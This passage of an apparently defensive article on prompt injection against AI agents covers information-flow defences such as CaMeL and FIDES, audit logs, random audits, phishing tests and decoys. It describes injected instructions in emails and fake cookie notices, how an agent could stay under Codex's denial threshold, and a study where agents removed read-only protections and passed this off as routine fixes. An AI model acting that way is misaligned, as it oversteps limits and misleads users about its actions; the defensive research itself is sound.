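CaMeL's planner writes its whole plan as a short program before any untrusted data arrives. FIDES plans one step at a time. Its planner may read hidden text if necessary, but doing so marks all its later decisions as untrusted and rules out many actions.

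In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules on. With the rules off, 21 succeeded, so hiding the text was not enough. Blocking every injection also depended on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every type of data field that the benchmark's attacks used, but a firm has to choose its labels without knowing which fields attackers will use.

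When FIDES blocks an action, it notifies the planner, which can try another way, but the user may never find out. Attacks that only change text don't trigger a block. An email could make the second model return an empty summary, so the clerk could still miss her urgent deadline. The software could label the summary as coming from untrusted text, but almost every summary of her mail would carry that label.

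Information can also leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of a program that takes a secret number and visits a website that many times. Anyone who can count the visits learns the number.

### What tracking costs

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected agent. Many of those tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES's rules are meant to prevent. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this comparison is unfair because an unprotected agent would need a person to approve its important actions. With o3-mini, an agent that asked for approval before every such action finished 24.3% of tasks without needing an approval. FIDES, which asked only when an action broke a rule,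 finished 50.1%, and a new version whose planner knew the rules finished 59.1%.

Asking about only some actions should cause less approval fatigue than asking about everything. But the study assumed that people would stop every harmful action they were asked about, and in the experiments on approval prompts, they often didn't.

AgentDojo may also understate how much tracking reduces an agent's usefulness. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it finds. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require this, and it includes helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks.

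Somebody also has to write the rules. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point out that CaMeL needs a rule for every tool, which leads to duplicated and inconsistent rules in a firm with hundreds of tools. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because it relies on a special interpreter and on rules written for each benchmark. The paper left out another defence because it would have required data tracking in 349 simulated environments.

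### Reversible actions and failing closed

A firm could let an agent take any action it can undo and require a person's approval for the rest. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that marks each action as reversible, irreversible or "compensatable", meaning that a further action can make up for it, as a correction does for a wrong announcement. They warn that systems often offer an undo button without establishing what it can restore. For instance, undoing a change to a shared file does not make people forget what they read in it.

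Reversibility doesn't reveal an attack, but it gives people longer to notice one before the harm is permanent. The interface can also help people notice. In one design, the user lists facts that must not change, and a separate model checks the screen for them instead of relying on the agent's report. The model won't check anything the user forgot to list. In a study with 37 people, participants felt more able to recover from errors and trusted the agent more with this interface than with a chat interface, even though the agent's results were the same. The recovery finding is about how people felt, and the extra trust is justified only if the model's checks are right.

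A check can also break down and give no answer. It "fails closed" if the action stays blocked, and "fails open" if the action goes ahead. Failing open is especially hard to notice, because a crashed check produces no refusals, just like a working check when there is nothing to refuse. Davidovich and colleagues made their sandbox fail closed by testing every restriction before each run and discarding the run if a test failed.

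Auto-review, OpenAI's guard for Codex, reports timeouts separately from denials, so a slow review does not look like an attack. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex also stops and warns the user after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. This can expose an agent that keeps trying to do something forbidden. But an agent that mixes its attempts with harmless requests could be denied nine times in every 50 reviews without triggering the warning, and an attack that Auto-review approves the first time isn't counted at all.

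### Exceptions, permitted harm and workarounds

Limits that interrupt work tempt people to write broad exceptions, like the rule for "python" commands that some of OpenAI's staff used. The newer version of FIDES allows a subtler exception. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the whole email trusted once instead of approving ten actions. Any instruction an attacker has hidden in that email then becomes trusted too, and the rule no longer stops the actions that instruction causes. Within OpenAI, administrators set some limits that users can't override. Someone else can also find a written exception later and narrow it, which is an advantage over careless approvals.

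Harm from permitted actions is harder to prevent, because even a perfectly enforced limit allows it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. The planner has to write instructions in advance for whatever might appear, such as closing a cookie notice. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent will click on it and land on the attacker's site while still following its approved plan. Labels help little here because the same click might log the user in or delete her files. The adapted agents also kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

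Agents may also work around a refusal in ways the user is unlikely to notice. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested three models in simulated coding sessions steered towards a read-only file. Each model got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 cases. A written instruction to leave such files alone stopped two of the models, but the third still got around the protection in 13 cases. In one case without the instruction, the agent recognised the protection as deliberate but announced its removal as a routine repair of file permissions. It did not ask the user first or mention the change again, so someone reading the log would have seen what looked like an ordinary fix. Lim and Neo do not report how often that happened.

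The agents in those sessions could remove the protection, so it was closer to a request than a fixed limit. A firm should enforce its limits with software the agent can't change, and have that software report refusals itself. The firm also needs to choose which refusals should interrupt someone. Blocked downloads are probably too common to justify an interruption, but an attempt to pay an account number taken from a web page justifies a call to the clerk.

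## Finding missed compromises afterwards

If an attack breaks no fixed rule and gets past the guard model, the system has no refusal to report. People will discover the attack only afterwards, if at all.

### How breaches come to light

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers targeted attacks that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025. Victims first found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outsider in 34%, and heard from the attackers in 14%. Attackers were the first to tell the victim in 44% of ransomware cases, because they have to announce themselves to demand a ransom, but an attacker secretly copying a firm's contracts has no reason to contact the firm.

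The median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. Longform, citing the same research, gives medians of nine days when victims found the breach themselves and 25 days when outsiders told them. Outsiders may mostly report breaches that the victim's own staff couldn't find, so the gap doesn't prove that in-house detection is faster.

eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives a second much-quoted figure that is far higher, an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. A few very long cases can pull up this average, and it includes containment time. The sample also differs. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* describes it as 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026.

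Both figures leave out breaches that nobody has discovered. Suppose attackers break into 100 firms and only 60 ever find out. The median for those 60 is the time by which 30 of them know, but half of all the victims don't know until the 50th discovery, which could come months later. If only 45 firms ever found out, fewer than half of the victims would ever know, but the published median could still be 14 days.

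These are also mostly ordinary break-ins. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of its findings, that the company does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. Nobody has published comparable discovery times for hijacked agents.

### When the agent uses the clerk's own login

Many security products look for signs of an outsider, such as malicious software or a login from an unfamiliar device. A hijacked agent may show neither, because it works in the clerk's browser under her name. The closest group in Mandiant's data is probably North Korean IT workers, who get hired and use the accounts their employer gives them. The median time to discover them was also 122 days. The comparison is loose, since these workers try to stay hidden for months and a hijacked agent may do its damage in a minute.

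The table compares ways of discovering two attacks in which the agent uses the clerk's login.

| Way of discovering it | Agent pays an attacker | Agent sends contracts to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about an unfamiliar login | No | No |
| Comparison with the agent's usual behaviour | If such payments are unusual | If the recipient or the volume is unusual |
| Message from an outsider | Likely, from the unpaid supplier | Only if the contracts turn up somewhere |
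| Message from the attacker | Unlikely | Only if the attacker wants a ransom |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the second method, in which software learns an agent's normal pattern of actions and flags departures from it, such as an odd sequence of steps or access to files the agent rarely opens. This will work poorly in an accounts department that changes suppliers' bank details every week, because a fraudulent change would look routine.

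Missed compromises are easier to find if the firm's records distinguish the agent from its user. When Microsoft 365 Copilot reads a file for an employee, the audit log is supposed to show that Copilot, rather than the employee, opened it. An investigator can then tell which actions the employee took herself.

### What a useful record contains

Ordinary security logs record that a program started, a file changed or a computer tried to connect to a website. OpenAI points out that they don't record why a coding agent did these things, so the investigator has to work that out. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for a single chain of records linking the user's request, the data the agent retrieved, its reasoning, its actions, any checks and approvals, and the final result.

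For the supplier fraud, the chain would start with the clerk's instruction to handle routine mail, followed by the email the agent read, the change from the old account number to the new one, the guard model's approval, and the payment. An investigator who knew only about the payment could trace it back to the email, then look for anything else the agent did after reading that email. With only separate lists of emails and payments, she would have to guess which email led to the payment.

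The record also has to come from software outside the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. These logs could help explain an honest mistake. But an attacker may have shaped the logged reasoning as well as the agent's final reply, so an investigator should check it against the actions that other software recorded.

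An attacker might also get the agent to erase evidence of the attack. *Authorization Architectures* reports that a cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wants logs that agents cannot tamper with. One method is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry then alters its fingerprint, which no longer matches the one used in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the firm should regularly send the latest one to a place the agent can't access.

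Complete records create a privacy problem, since they may contain customers' data, private messages and the details of every task. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing fingerprints of an action's inputs and outputs instead of the contents. An investigator who already has the suspicious file can use its fingerprint to confirm that the agent sent it, but she can't work out what the agent sent from a fingerprint alone. A firm could keep full contents for payments and outgoing files, where it would need them most, and fingerprints for the rest.

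Firms often delete logs too early. Mandiant found that intrusions using the stealthy malware BRICKSTORM lasted an average of 393 days, while many organisations keep logs for 90 days. By the time they discover such an intrusion, they have already deleted the entries showing how it began.

### The entries Copilot did not write

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that anyone could cause this by asking Copilot to summarise a file without including a link to it in the summary.

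An employee planning to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential files without leaving a record. It could also happen by accident. Korman found the flaw when he was trying to produce log entries to test a product and noticed that some were missing. He later learned that Michael Bargury of another security company, Zenity, had reported the problem about a year earlier.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Korman says the company told him it did not plan to inform customers. Pistachio sells security monitoring, so it benefits from publicity about unreliable logs, but Microsoft accepted the report and changed the product. A customer investigating a leak from before the fix might find no sign of access in the log and wrongly conclude that nobody had used Copilot to read the file.

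A customer could have discovered the gap in the log by having Copilot read a known file every day, with the request worded in different ways, and checking that each reading was recorded. Mandiant more generally advises firms to test regularly whether important systems produce the records they expect. It also recommends an alert for when a log unexpectedly stops, but Copilot's other entries kept arriving, so the alert would not have gone off. Tamper-proof storage would not have helped either, because it protects only entries that exist.

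### When an AI system reads the records

Few firms have enough staff to review everything their agents do, so some have an AI triage system read the records first. OpenAI does this when a security alert concerns its coding agent, Codex. Its security team then uses the system's analysis to decide whether the action was expected, a harmless mistake or something worse.

The triage system could save investigators hours of searching and might find connections they would miss. But it starts from an alert, so it misses any action that never triggered one. The results it reads may also include text from an attacker's web page or email, which could contain instructions aimed at the triage system. Anthropic keeps such text away from its guard model for this reason, but a triage system needs more of it because an investigation has to establish what the agent read.

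OpenAI gives no error rate for its triage system. Suppose a firm lets a similar system close alerts without human review. The system receives 10,000 alerts, 20 of which are real attacks, and closes 9,800, including two of the attacks. Staff investigate the remaining 200 and find 18 attacks. The system looks excellent to them, and they have no evidence of the other two. If someone rereads a random 200 of the closed alerts, the chance of finding at least one of the two missed attacks is only about 4%.

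### Random audits

A random audit can help estimate how many attacks a filter may have missed, but it is a poor way to find a particular one. The auditor picks messages at random from those the filter delivered and investigates each one, whether or not it looks suspicious.

Suppose she checks 1,000 messages and finds no attacks. If a share p of all delivered messages are attacks, the chance of a clean sample is

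(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

If a reviewer checks 1,000 messages and finds no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would contain no attacks about 5% of the time. For any large sample of n messages with no attacks, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. If the reviewer finds one attack in the 1,000, the limit rises to about 4.7 in 1,000.

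In a large organisation, even a low rate of missed attacks can mean many attacks. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the health system UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. If auditors checked 1,000 of the 15 million delivered messages and found no attacks, the 15 million could still contain up to 45,000. To lower that limit to 150 attacks, or one in 100,000 messages, auditors would have to check about 300,000 messages and find none.

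An audit also estimates the share of delivered messages that are attacks, which is different from the filter's miss rate, the share of attacks that it delivers. The invented firm's filter delivered 99,050 messages, 50 of which were attacks. An audit of 1,000 delivered messages would find no attacks about 60% of the time. The firm could then say with 95% confidence that the filter had delivered no more than about 296 attacks. Since the filter blocked 950, its miss rate could be as high as 24%, when the true rate is 5%. The firm therefore can't tell from a clean audit of this size whether its filter is good or bad.

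These limits assume that the auditor recognises every attack she examines. If she recognises only 70%, the upper limit after finding no attacks in 1,000 messages rises from 3 to about 4.3 in 1,000. She should therefore look beyond the email itself, for instance by phoning the supplier to confirm a changed account number. Such checks are slow, so a firm will learn more by auditing risky messages separately. If it receives 200 emails a year asking to change bank details, it can check them all.

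### Estimating from two checks

Two incomplete checks can also give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose that an audit finds 40 missed attacks and employees report 30, with 12 attacks on both lists. The firm knows of 58 different attacks. The audit found 12 of the 30 that employees reported, or 40%. If it found the same share of all missed attacks, then its 40 finds are 40% of the total:

total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

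About 42 attacks therefore remain unseen. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With an overlap of only 12, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 75 to 145 for the total.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to be on the other. That is often false, because some attacks, such as clumsy phishing emails, are easy for both employees and auditors to spot. The table varies only the overlap between the lists. There are always 100 missed attacks, of which the audit finds 40 and employees report 30.

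| On both lists | Known attacks | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 58 | 100 | 42 | 42 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

In the last row, the audit also found every attack that employees reported. The firm would conclude that it had found everything, when it had missed 60 attacks. The estimate can also be too high. For example, if the audit covers mainly the finance department and most reports come from sales, the overlap will be small even if few attacks were missed.

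Auditing a random sample can remove much of the problem. If the auditor examines a random 40% of all delivered mail and recognises every attack in it, they are as likely to find a subtle attack as an obvious one. The estimate is then sound even if employees report only the obvious attacks. But for the clerk's firm, 40% is almost 40,000 messages. An auditor without time to read that many will probably search for suspicious messages instead, and so find many of the same attacks that employees noticed.

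Employees can supply the second list for a long time. In *Phishing in Organizations*, a 15-month study involving more than 14,000 people, employees kept reporting suspicious emails throughout. Their reports quickly revealed new phishing campaigns, and the company could manage the workload. Using two AI systems to produce the lists is less promising because different models often fail on the same cases.

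### Planted tests as measurement

A firm can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting harmless imitation attacks, because it knows how many it planted. Airports do this on a large scale. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer reports it. The officer immediately learns whether the threat was a test.

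Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), examined about 1.2 million of these tests at one European airport and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more of the false images also did better in the covert tests. An officer one standard deviation above average on the images had almost 50% higher odds of catching a real item.

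However, the images were easier to spot than the real items. Officers caught 79% of the items in covert tests, while their average for the images rose to around 90% over the four years. Some images look artificial, and officers may have learned to recognise others that the airport had used for a long time.

If planted test emails are easier to notice than real attacks, the firm will underestimate how many attacks got through. In the invented example, the clerk noticed 20 of the 50 attacks that passed the filter. If she also notices 40% of the planted emails, the firm correctly estimates that 20 / 0.4 = 50 attacks got through. If the planted emails are so easy that she notices 80%, the estimate falls to 25, half the true number.

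A firm also needs many tests to judge one person. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 X-ray images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. By their formula, 12 tests would give only about 0.2. If phishing tests are about as informative as X-ray tests, an employer that sends one test email a month and disciplines the worst performers after a year may be punishing bad luck.

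In the largest recent trial of phishing tests, UC San Diego Health sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), counted a click on the link as a failure. The failure rate ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. A security department could therefore cut its reported failure rate by a factor of 17 by switching from the vacation email to the password email.

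Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked on at least one test email. If everyone had been equally likely to click on each email, the figure would have been about two-thirds. The failures were therefore only moderately concentrated in a careless minority, and retraining the people who failed one test would not have prevented most later failures.

The trial measured how people responded to emails that Microsoft's filter might have blocked if the health system had not set it to let them through. In two of the months, the health system got this setting wrong for some employees, and the filter quarantined nearly all of their test emails. Real attacks that reach the inbox have passed the filter without such help and may be harder to recognise. The trial also counted employees who ignored the email as successes, although they might not have noticed anything wrong. To learn about silent failures,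 a firm should count how many people report a test and measure how soon the first report arrives.

### Planted tests as training

Many firms use the same emails to train employees, showing a page of advice only to those who click. To measure the effect, Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, which saw only an error page.

Trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Few paid much attention to the lesson, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than those who received one but did not complete it. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who completed a page of written advice did no better than those who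 did not finish it. But the interactive lessons required people to answer every question, and fewer people completed them, so those who did may still have been a more careful group.

Other studies' results range from harmful to very good. *Phishing in Organizations* found that this kind of training could make people more likely to fall for phishing. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) found a benefit but attributed it to the periodic reminder that phishing exists, because employees rarely read the lesson. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months, but the full workforce of more than 1,300 people took part, apparently with no untrained group for comparison. The choice of email alone can change the failure rate seventeenfold, so the controlled trials deserve more weight.

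Phishing tests train people to recognise attacks. Training can also let them experience a failure of the system they rely on. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an automatic aid that detected and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of ten faults during practice, and the experimenter made sure they knew about the misses.

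In the main session, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to respond in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. The experiment had only 23 usable participants, but the difference is large.

The two groups did about equally well at the aid's next miss. The students who had only been warned had presumably learned from the first miss, which became obvious as the simulated cabin's condition got worse. A clerk whose filter misses a fraud may never find out, so planting a miss and explaining it to her afterwards could help her more than another warning.

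The benefit did not extend to other failures. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch for missed alarms. A firm would therefore have to give staff separate practice with a filter that misses an attack and an assistant that gives false advice. Such a limited benefit is easier to reconcile than a general one with the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias.

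Using the same tests for measurement and teaching causes problems. Frequent tests make attacks seem more common, which should counteract the prevalence effect, but the results then come from people who expect to be tested. Their vigilance may also end when the tests do. Buser and colleagues also warn that an officer may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test image. A firm could reserve some new, unannounced tests for measurement and use the familiar ones for teaching.

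### Decoys and separate notices

A decoy credential is a fake password or account that nobody has any reason to use. A firm might leave one in a file that its agent can read. If somebody later tries to log in with it, the firm knows that the file has leaked, and if each file holds a different decoy, it knows which one. The alarm should go off when someone tries to use the decoy, rather than when the agent reads the file, because the agent may read it during normal work. Legitimate users almost never cause an alarm.

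Decoy passwords set off an alarm only if the thief tries one. If a list of 200 passwords includes five decoys, a thief who tries every password will set off the alarm, but one who tries 20 at random has a 41% chance of doing so. A thief who wants only the firm's contracts, and so tries none of the passwords, will not set it off.

For payments, the firm can ask its bank to text the clerk whenever someone pays a new account. The bank writes the message from the payment order it received, so the message gives the real destination even if the agent's summary names the usual supplier. A text is safer than an email because an assistant that had followed an attacker's instructions might leave an emailed notice out of the morning summary.

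People can ignore these notices like any others, so the bank should send them only for unusual payments. Attackers can also imitate them, so the clerk should call the number on her bank card, not one in the message. If the bank holds a first payment to a new account for a day, she has time to stop it instead of having to try to get the money back.

The firm can also notify a supplier whenever anyone changes that supplier's bank details. Software that the agent can't control could send a text to the phone number the firm had on file before the change, since an email might go to a mailbox that the attacker has broken into. The supplier knows whether it has changed banks, and would otherwise hear nothing until its next invoice went unpaid.
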